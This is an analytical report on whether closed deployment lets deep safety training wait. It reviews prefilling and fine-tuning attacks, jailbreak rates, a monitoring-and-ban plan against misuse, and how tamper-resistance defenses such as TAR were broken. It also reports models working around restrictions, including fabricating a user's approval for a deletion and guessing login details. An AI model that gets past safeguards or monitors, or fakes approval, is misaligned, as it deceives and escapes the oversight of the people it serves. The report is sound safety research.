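# Do secure weights and closed deployment make deep safety training a low research priority?

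## What is deep safety training, and what does keeping a model closed protect?

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. In current models, anyone who can alter the model can undo that training cheaply. But many of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, where outsiders cannot alter them. One argument is that research on safety training that lasts, or deep safety training, can therefore wait. Judging that argument requires knowing how developers make and release models, and distinguishing the two properties that "deep" can refer to.

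### How a model gets its safety training

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight, and the weights together hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To answer a request, it uses the request and what it has written so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends.

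In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text competently but does not reliably refuse any kind of request.

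Safety training comes after pretraining, as part of what developers call post-training. In one common method, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In another, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the training rewards the ones people prefer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same order, with pretraining followed by further training toward the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution.

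Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it better at drafting legal documents. Like safety training, it changes the model's weights so that some answers become more likely and others less likely, so it can undo safety training, on purpose or by accident.

### Closed deployment and open weights

Under closed deployment, the developer keeps a model's weights secret and offers the model only through its own servers, which customers reach through an app or from their own programs. Some developers also sell fine-tuning access, where the customer supplies examples, the developer runs the training, and the customer uses the altered model without receiving its weights. Open-weight models have weights that anyone can download. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best of these less than a year behind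 the leading closed models. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps abilities spread even from models whose weights stay secret.

Closed deployment lets the developer surround a model with system-level safeguards, protections outside the model such as filters, monitoring, identity checks and bans. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a person who runs an open-weight model at home can switch the filters off. The developer can also recall a closed model. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

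These outer protections provide much of a closed model's safety. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. The public gets Fable, with extra safeguards that block risky tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organizations get Mythos, with some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic's staff also use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, for tests and research. They used one to measure how well Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, because refusals can hide what a model can do. This whole arrangement depends on weight security, the measures that stop outsiders and insiders from copying the weights.

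### Where the word "shallow" comes from

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes a model's behavior mainly over the first few tokens of its answers. They studied two small open-weight families, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, each with a base version and a safety-trained version.

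On a set of 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model, which has had no safety training, produced harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When researchers started its response with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. Base models learn in pretraining that text that begins as a refusal usually ends as one. Safety training can therefore score well by teaching little more than the opening words.

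To see whether it does, they compared the two versions token by token. They took a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $y$, which a GPT-3.5 model stripped of its safeguards had written, and gave both versions the request plus the answer up to position $k$. Then they measured how far the two predictions for the next token differed:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{t} \pi_{\text{safe}}(t \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(t \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(t \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

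Here $\pi(t \mid x, y_{<k})$ is the probability that a model assigns to token $t$, and the sum is zero when the two models make identical predictions. In both families, the difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a response contains some harmful text, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The whole answer then has probability 0 × 1 = 0, so the model passes any test that consists only of asking for it. But if someone inserts the first token another way, the model is certain to produce the rest.

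One such means is prefilling, which is starting the model's answer for it. The safety-trained version of Llama gave almost no harmful answers when asked normally. With the first five tokens of a harmful answer in place, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with forty tokens, 57.0%. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers raised the rate of harmful output from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates of the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The biggest changes were again in the first few tokens.

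Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to how models are trained. People who write example answers don't write ones that start giving a bomb recipe and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever starts a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalized for one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that even when the training examples contain long refusals, the model learns little from the words after "I cannot" because they are easy to predict. It also describes attacks that insert text partway through an answer, so protecting only the opening would not be enough.

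The finding mostly holds for models newer than Llama-2, which dates from 2023 and is tiny by present standards. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several newer models, including gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but after 100 tokens it refused less than 25% of the time. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found the same weakness across the 50 recent open-weight models it examined. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallowness as a known property of current models.

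Researchers can extend the effect of safety training further into the answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama on 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal, mixed with ordinary examples to keep the model useful. When an answer began with forty harmful tokens, harmful output fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, and scores on general ability tests barely changed. After 500 harmful tokens, however, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way refused only about 40% of the time. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that raised average suppression of harmful text between tokens 20 and 100 from its baseline's 3.3 to 9.0 on a logarithmic scale.

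### Two meanings of depth

Counting tokens measures one kind of failure, but whether deep safety training deserves a large research effort depends on two broader properties. Treating them as one property causes much confusion.

Resistance to removal, also called tamper resistance, is the effort, in examples, computing time and skill, needed to undo safety training on purpose. It is currently low. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, deleted 1.3% of the units in the safety-trained Llama-2-7B. The average rate of harmful answers rose from 10% to 66%, while general ability dropped by little more than one point. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, in which case defenses built to resist removal can only increase the effort required.

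Breadth of generalization is how far good behavior carries over to situations the safety training did not cover, and how well it survives later training that nobody intends to be harmful. For example, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama on harmless data to summarize conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%.

A model's safety training can have some breadth but little resistance to fine-tuning. The Llama model whose safety training Qi and colleagues deepened is a modest example. The extra training covered answers with a harmful start, but the model also held up better against optimized strings of characters added to a request. On one test set, the success rate of these attacks fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the model's safety training. This is to be expected, because a model's good behavior, however broad,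 depends on its current weights, and an attacker who fine-tunes the model changes those weights.

Conversely, a model can be hard to retrain for misuse and still behave badly. A developer can leave texts on dangerous biology out of pretraining, so that an attacker has to teach the model the subject instead of just removing its refusals. Casper and colleagues consider the evidence so far favorable to filtering out whole scientific fields, though one attempt with gpt-oss did not work. They find that filtering gives less durable protection for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. A model that knows no virology may also still mislead its user or delete files it shouldn't.

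Resistance matters once somebody can change the weights, which the developer of a closed model tries to prevent, but the model needs breadth every time it runs, however well the developer guards it.

### Six routes to harm

Five of the six routes below involve misuse, in which a person uses the model to do harm. One of these is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. The sixth route is misalignment, in which the model pursues aims or uses methods that neither its developer nor its user wanted. The last column lists which sense of depth would help against each route, as inferred from the definitions.

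| Route | What closed deployment blocks | What it leaves open | Relevant depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks by customers | Prefilling, if the developer disables it; filters stop some other attempts, and bans stop some repeat offenders | Cleverly worded requests. Skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time in ten tries, per the *International AI Safety Report* | Breadth |
| Fine-tuning by customers | All of it, if the developer sells no fine-tuning access; otherwise the developer can screen the examples and test the result | Training that strips safeguards through the service itself, as Zhang and colleagues did with OpenAI's | Both |
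| Stolen weights | Downloading by the public; weight security has to stop everyone else | Everything, after a theft: the thief runs the model without filters or monitoring | Resistance |
| Insiders | Access by staff who have no need of the weights, if the company enforces such limits | Staff with legitimate access to weights or to helpful-only models | Resistance, but not where a helpful-only model already exists |
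| Open-weight release | Release of this one model, for as long as its developer chooses | Comparable models that other developers release | Resistance |
| The model's own unwanted actions | Some of them, when monitoring catches them; the developer can also withdraw or retrain the model | Actions that the monitoring misses or catches too late | Breadth |

A closed developer can block prefilling, in which a user writes the start of the model's answer. Much of the evidence that safety training is shallow comes from prefilling, and Anthropic has generally not let outside customers do it since Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic still tests for a weaker attack, in which someone fills the earlier part of a conversation with harmful answers that the model never gave. The attacks still available to customers require more ingenuity, and researchers judge a defense by how well it withstands adaptive attacks,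 which attackers design with knowledge of that defense.

Theft is harder to assess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it also warns that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

Keeping a model closed protects least against the model's own actions. Anthropic monitored outputs from its internal use of Fable 5.1 and found that in fewer than one in 10,000 of them, the model worked around a restriction to finish a task. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Training can instill such habits. Some of the training tasks for Mythos 5.1 presented a login screen but no password, and the scoring favored attempts to get in anyway. Anthropic then built a test from other computer environments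 that had not had this flaw in training. Every Claude model it had deployed tried to guess the login details in every run.

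## What is the argument that depth can wait?

If a few updates to the weights can strip out a model's safety training, the simplest protection may be to keep outsiders away from the weights. In its strongest form, the argument for waiting goes like this:

1. The cheap, reliable way to undo a model's safety training is to change its weights.
2. While a model stays closed, only its developer can change them.
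3. System-level safeguards can deal with the threat that remains, jailbreaks.
4. Research effort is scarce, and other safety work would prevent more harm for the same effort.
5. So research on deep safety training should rank low for as long as the most dangerous models stay closed.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical, so evidence could overturn any of them. Premise 4 is only partly empirical. How much harm a research project prevents is a hard factual question, but ranking projects also requires deciding how much a wave of fraud matters compared with a pandemic.

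The conclusion also requires a premise missing from the list, that depth matters only when somebody is trying to defeat the training. If shallow training also makes models misbehave when nobody is attacking them, even perfectly secure weights wouldn't settle the question. And people who say that depth research can wait, rather than that it isn't worth doing, are assuming it could catch up quickly if weights leaked or developers started releasing them.

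The fine-tuning experiments on Llama-2 support premise 1 well. Premise 2 depends on weight security and on what fine-tuning access developers sell. The premise about jailbreaks looks weakest, since people regularly jailbreak closed models, but it has a careful published defense.

### A plan that tolerates jailbreaks

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* makes the fullest case that developers can tolerate jailbreaks. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote it in January 2024 with contributions from his colleague Buck Shlegeris. Greenblatt considered a future in which dangerous models are no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 and Claude 2 were then, and asked whether a company could still prevent catastrophes.

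For biological weapons, the plan relies on attackers needing a lot of help from the model. Greenblatt had in mind a small team without top expertise that keeps getting stuck and needs the equivalent of many hours of expert advice. That would take at least hundreds of queries, possibly thousands.

The company would leave virology and synthetic biology out of its main model's training data. Customers who need biology would use a separate model, which would require something like a passport and cost perhaps five times the usual price. Several AI monitors would check the traffic, each built differently so that one trick is unlikely to fool them all. Some might read only the question, others only the answer or a paraphrase. Human experts would then read the most suspicious queries, perhaps 1% of the total. Anyone they caught seeking a weapon would permanently lose access and face an FBI investigation.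 The company would also ban users who attempt a jailbreak.

The company would also train the biology model to refuse questions about bioterrorism, but Redwood Research says this step isn't very important to the proposal, which relies more on bans. Someone attacking an open-weight model at home can try thousands of variations and keep whichever succeeds, whereas a single failed attempt on the company's model may get an attacker banned. To test the plan, the company would hire biologists and language-model experts to act as attackers. It should find that they can't make even 50 varied queries without a very high chance of getting caught.

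The argument takes a different form for cybercrime. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model no better than they are does damage mainly by making hacking cheaper, and it must be used many times to do much damage that way. Greenblatt guessed that keeping the damage under $100 million might mean keeping criminal queries under about 100,000. The company can therefore miss many more harmful queries than in biology, but it has fewer safeguards available. It can't easily remove hacking skills from a model that it sells for programming, and it may be unable to require a passport from every customer.

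### How bad can the monitors be?

An attacker needs many queries, and the company has to catch only one of them. If the monitors catch each query with probability $c$, and the attacker needs $n$ queries, then

$$P(\text{caught in time}) = 1 - (1 - c)^n$$

Redwood Research supposes that people can read the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, which is a thousand a day for a service that receives a million. Even if each of a competent attacker's queries has a 95% chance of escaping this review, the company would catch an attacker who sends 100 queries 99.4% of the time, because the chance that all 100 escape is 0.95^100, or 0.6%.

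The result depends heavily on both inputs:

| Chance of catching each query | Queries the attacker needs | Chance of catching the attacker in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 99.4% |
| 5% | 20 | 64% |
| 5% | 5 | 23% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 39% |
| 0.5% | 20 | 10% |

The system could also fail if many people attacked it. If 200 attackers each had a 99.4% chance of being caught, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 70%. Redwood Research proposes a tripwire to address this. If there are ever more than three open FBI investigations into weapon-building with the company's models, the company shuts down the service or makes the monitoring much more reliable. If the attackers came one after another, the chance that one succeeded before the fourth arrest would be only about 2%. The tripwire would help less if many of them started in the same week.

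A more serious problem is that the formula treats queries as independent, whereas an attacker who finds a bypass will reuse it. Suppose a tenth of attackers have a bypass that works every time, and the monitors catch 5.6% of everybody else's queries. The average catch rate is still 5%, but about 10% of attackers now get through instead of 0.6%. In the extreme case, the monitors catch one attacker in twenty at the first query and never catch the rest, so the chance of catching an attacker falls from 99.4% to 5%. Greenblatt's mixture of differently built monitors is meant to prevent this. The bans are also meant to help, because an attacker who can't experiment has trouble finding out which bypass is reliable.

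The number of queries needed may also shrink as models improve. A model that surpasses human experts at, say, designing toxic molecules might do the hard part of the work in a handful of answers. Greenblatt accepted this in later discussion and found the prospect scary, but he thought that it might not happen until AI had already transformed the world, and that a person could screen every request to narrower systems. Queries have also become harder to count. In 2024 a query was a question with an answer, but *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a model doing more than a week of largely autonomous genomics research. One request can now set off a great deal of work, although each step gives a monitor something to inspect.

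### Do the monitors need to be robust too?

Greenblatt was responding to Aidan O'Gara, who had argued that AI safety researchers should put more effort into making models withstand attacks. O'Gara liked Greenblatt's plan but pointed out that its automated monitors are also AI models, which attackers can fool. Robustness would be unnecessary only if a company had people read every query.

O'Gara estimated the cost of having people check every query. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month. If a subscriber made ten queries a day and each took 15 seconds to read, a human monitor would spend 75 minutes a month on that subscriber. This would cost $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour, or $18.75 at $15 an hour, and the higher figure is nearly the whole subscription. Google Search handles about 3 trillion searches a year, so checking them at a cent each would cost $30 billion, around two-thirds of O'Gara's estimate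 of the profit from search. Automated monitors could cut these costs by 99% if they could safely exclude 99% of queries from human review, but published attacks often beat detection systems 50% or even 100% of the time.

Greenblatt replied that the company needs monitors to rank queries by suspicion, so that people can read the top 0.01% to 1%, and to place a dangerous query in that group occasionally, but doesn't need them to clear 99% of queries as safe. On O'Gara's own figures, reading 1% of a subscriber's queries would cost about six cents a month at the lowest wage. Greenblatt also suspected that the attackers in those published studies could try repeatedly and had not faced a varied group of monitors.

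O'Gara agreed about the repeated tries, but said other researchers had done about as well against Claude, which had several defenses working together. As far as O'Gara knew, Claude's developer did not ban people for attempting misuse, so nobody had tested that part of the plan. O'Gara thought Claude 2 could probably already catch 5% of dangerous queries while wrongly flagging only one harmless query in a thousand. O'Gara worried about later systems, especially those that take images, where attacks might get past the monitors more than 95% of the time, the point at which the calculation starts to fail. Greenblatt answered that some monitors could ignore the images and judge only the output text.

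By the end, both thought that better robustness would help considerably, but they differed over whether the plan needs it. Later experience supports O'Gara on one point. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that making its classifiers, the small AI systems that screen requests and answers, robust to jailbreaks takes further research and testing. But that research is on monitors, so it could go ahead while deeper safety training for the main model waits.

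### What the plan doesn't cover

Redwood Research acknowledges that the plan doesn't help with open-weight models. Greenblatt suggests withholding models from public release if they make bioweapons much easier to build, at least until defenses improve.

Greenblatt says the situation is "notably more complicated" when customers can fine-tune a model. A customer could teach the model information that the monitors lack, and the monitors might then fail to detect a dangerous answer. One remedy would be to offer fine-tuning of powerful models only under large corporate contracts. The plan also doesn't cover stolen weights, though Greenblatt said separately that preventing theft seemed very useful.

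The plan also sets aside misalignment. Greenblatt expected the solutions to misuse and misalignment to be mostly separate, and bans don't deter a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model GPT-6 Astra calls alignment the primary lever against misaligned behavior and monitoring an additional layer. Redwood's plan against misuse puts more emphasis on monitoring than on alignment.

Redwood Research mentions that between one and thirty very good answers might be enough to help a bioterrorist. If the company catches 5% of such queries, it has a 79% chance of catching an attacker who needs thirty answers, but only a 5% chance if the attacker needs one. Greenblatt doubted that so few answers would help much, but called the question a possible crux.

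The plan covers only people who use a closed model as customers, don't fine-tune it, and need a lot of help, so it doesn't show that depth can wait in general.

### How deployed safeguards have held up

Since 2024, companies have built much of what Greenblatt described. Besides safety training, Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring among its defenses. It also keeps data on all use of its strongest models for 30 days to look for attacks that span many requests.

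The best evidence on how hard these systems are to break comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose experts attack them with developers' cooperation. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. Davies, who works at AISI, gives the times in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) as seven hours for the newer model and ten minutes for the older one. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested. Protection also varied by type of request. In one comparison by Davies, it took five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. A model's capability was only weakly related to how well it resisted attack ($R^2 = 0.097$). Davies attributes the gains to engineering effort, which is encouraging for premise 3 because a company can decide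 to spend more on engineering.

Seven hours is not long for a determined group, though. The most worrying results concern universal jailbreaks, which work on harmful requests across a whole field and so come close to the bypass that works every time. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces them against the best-defended systems. That spring, its testers took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

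Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, did better. Anthropic reported that a public bounty program produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of attempts. AISI, however, made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. The bounty firm 0DIN checked how many of the jailbreaks it already knew still worked. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because testing stopped early.

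On June 12 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had used another jailbreak to get the model to identify some software flaws. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone until July 1. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that a new classifier now blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The fix took under three weeks and did not require deeper safety training. But the classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests, and the jailbreak had taken a leading model off the market even though it gave attackers nothing new.

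In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic predicts that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. It aims to make such attacks slow and expensive enough that it can notice and shut them down before anyone uses them widely, which is essentially Greenblatt's strategy. On this view, a jailbreak's severity and duration are what matter. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale based on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system in November.

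Not every closed developer has defenses this good. In July, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) tested four leading models against 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by experts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 from experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
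|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Finding none in 1,000 random tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, as a serious attacker's would. So the two zeros show only that these systems stop common attacks. The other two rows count against premise 3 as a general claim, since an attacker blocked by one company can go to another. But they add little to the case for depth research, because Timm and colleagues say the weaker developers could fix these holes with publicly described defenses that their competitors already use.

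In November, models still differed in how well they resisted attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and nobody got banned, an attacker who kept trying would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of success against Astra and about 12 against Neon.

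These figures all measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards. Greenblatt's calculation depends on the chance that a competent attacker is caught and banned while trying, which none of these tests measures. The company may detect a six-hour search and close the account in the first hour. It may also fail to notice the search, or the attacker may practice on another company's model first.

There is some evidence on whether outer safeguards can make up for weak training. When a researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that getting past the model's refusals does not disable its separate safeguards, as SecurityWeek reported. GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer example. It refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for the whole system. This is what we would expect if premise 3 were true, but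 it is suggestive at best because the two sets of tests were different.

OpenAI nevertheless improved the training, and *Path to Astra* (2026) describes new techniques that raised the refusal rate on those tests to 91.5%. OpenAI did this even though the model was closed and already had classifiers and account monitoring, because it judged that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The higher refusal rate is a form of breadth, though, not resistance to removal.

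### What is depth research worth?

A simple sum helps to keep the parts of the argument apart. For each of the six routes to harm, from jailbreaks to the model's own unwanted actions, take the probability $p$ of serious harm by that route over some period, the size $H$ of the harm, and the share $s$ of it that the added depth would avert. The value of a depth research program is then

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \times H_i \times s_i$$

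The program is worth funding and staffing if $V$ is larger than $W$, the harm that the best other use of the same effort would avert. Premises 1 and 2 amount to the claim that $p$ is small for fine-tuning, theft and insiders as long as the developer controls who has access to the weights. Premise 3 is that safeguards have already made $p$ small for jailbreaks. Premise 4 is that $W$ is large.

The numbers below are invented, purely to show how the sum behaves. Harm is in arbitrary units, and $W$ is set at 1.

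| Route | Probability of harm | Size of harm | Share averted by depth | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks by customers | 10% | 100 | 2% | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning by customers | 2% | 100 | 5% | 0.10 |
| Stolen weights | 5% | 300 | 1% | 0.15 |
| Insiders | 1% | 300 | 1% | 0.03 |
| Open-weight release | 20% | 100 | 2% | 0.40 |
| The model's own unwanted actions | 10% | 300 | 3% | 0.90 |
| Total | | | | 1.78 |

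The first four rows cover the ways people might misuse a closed model. They add up to 0.48, so someone who looks only at misuse would conclude that depth can wait. Adding the other two rows, with the estimates for jailbreaks and theft unchanged, raises the total to 1.78, which favors depth. But if depth averted only 0.3% of the harm from the model's own actions, instead of 3%, the total would drop to 0.97, just too low to favor depth. A tenfold change in that one row is therefore enough to reverse the result, and the share that depth averts is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate.

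The kind of depth the program pursues also matters. With these numbers, work on resistance to removal would count towards fine-tuning, theft, insiders and open weights, for at most 0.68. Work on breadth would count towards jailbreaks, fine-tuning and the model's own actions, for at most 1.20. The sum leaves out a possible benefit of both, which is that better training might let a developer loosen its filters. At launch Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model, a real drawback for researchers that isn't among the harms in the table.

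The people in the 2024 debate disagreed less about $W$ than it might seem. O'Gara wanted more robustness research but thought it should make up no more than 5% or 10% of the output of safety-focused researchers. Redwood Research thought that for most people, work on preventing misuse of closed models does less good than work on preventing an AI takeover by misaligned systems. That ranking counts against resistance to removal, which is mainly a defense against misuse, but not obviously against breadth, which is part of the misalignment work Redwood would put first.

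## Can safety training be made hard to remove?

Research on making safety training hard to remove is worth little if nobody can do it, however much harm tampering might cause. Llama-2 lost most of its refusals after six weight updates. Since 2023, researchers have published more than a dozen methods meant to increase the number of updates needed. One of the best known is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance).

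### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them in any way, but who won't use a large fraction of the compute that pretraining took. An attacker with that much compute could train a model with no safeguards. The aim is therefore to increase the compute needed to remove the safeguards, not to make removal impossible.

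Their main experiments tried to stop Llama-3-8B-Instruct from using expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They first gave the model an ordinary safeguard, which scrambles its internal activity on text about the forbidden subject. Fine-tuning undoes this kind of safeguard easily, so they then added resistance with two nested loops:

1. The inner loop plays the attacker. It takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it on the forbidden subject for 64 steps, where a step is one update of the weights.
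2. The training measures how well the attack on the copy worked.
3. The outer loop adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well, while preserving the model's performance on harmless text.
4. The process repeats 750 times, with attacks drawn from a varied set.

In symbols, the training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}} \big[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta)) \big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

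Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attack fails, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the model still works well on harmless text. The two $\lambda$s weight these goals, and for weapons knowledge the ratio was four to one in favor of resistance.

In the third step, TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, because tracing exactly how a change to an original weight affects all 64 steps of the attack would take a lot of computation. For example, if an attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 2.3, TAR computes which way the weight should move from 2.3 to spoil the attack, then moves the original weight from 2.0 in that direction.

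The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results from rewarding entropy, which means spreading the model's predictions evenly over the possible next tokens, than from maximizing the attacker's training error. When they maximized the error, it rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then came back down. Rewarding entropy eventually impeded the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

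TAR appeared to resist fine-tuning attacks well. On multiple-choice questions about chemical weapons, where guessing scores 25%, the undefended model scored 47.8%. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model scored 27.6% on average, compared with 42.3% for the best competing method. In one 1,000-step attack on the biology version, the attacker made no further progress after step 200. The original paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on tests with 28 attacks.

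TAR had visible weaknesses from the start. The chemistry safeguard cut the model's general knowledge score from 68.2% to 57.9%. Two of the 28 attacks succeeded, both using a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of weights. When Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to refusals instead of weapons knowledge, the success rate of jailbreaks after tampering fell only from 72.5% to 63.9%. In the abstract of a revised version, they claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning.

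### What happened when others attacked it

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran the published attacks on TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise is a defense that pushes a model's internal representation of harmful material toward random noise. Its developers had reported that a model defended this way still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

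In their first test, Qi and colleagues used the original team's model, code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them differently in each of five runs. At two of the learning rates, which set the size of each update, the worst run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one. TAR had the same problem. Qi and colleagues could reproduce the published RepNoise figures with shuffling turned off, but those figures came from only one ordering of the data, and an attacker can try as many as they like.

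Other small changes also altered the results, such as running the same attack with different software, slightly changing the training settings or reformatting the test questions. Qi and colleagues conclude that neither defense can yet stop an attacker who adapts, though both may make attacks harder in some cases.

Repeated attempts work against the defender here, though they help a company that monitors its customers. If a defense holds in four out of five attacks, someone who runs the attack five times has a 67% chance of breaking it at least once, and with ten runs the chance is 89%. A failed run uses some computing time but doesn't get the attacker banned.

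Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, *TamperBench*, using nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings to find the most damaging one. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general ability test, because a model that complies with every request but has lost much of its ability is of little use to a criminal.

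Every one of the 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most damaging attack overall, which combined fine-tuning with jailbreaking techniques, averaged 0.84 and produced the highest score on 14 models. But plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82, so attackers don't need a sophisticated method. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made the models more harmful.

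The hardened models did little better. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the largest improvement Hossain and colleagues report among the five. But the TAR model's general ability score was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to three models. Four of the defenses left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models that already had safety training. Two others severely damaged the Llama models and still left them harmful after an attack.

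They did find some benefit against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps with only 2% harmful data. After they tuned a defense called Booster for this attack, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on the model Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Against the full-strength attack, every model still scored 0.82 or above with the tuned defenses. A careless customer, or one trying to avoid notice, might submit roughly this kind of data to a fine-tuning service, with a few harmful examples in a mostly harmless dataset, so the result could matter more for closed models than for open ones.

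### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

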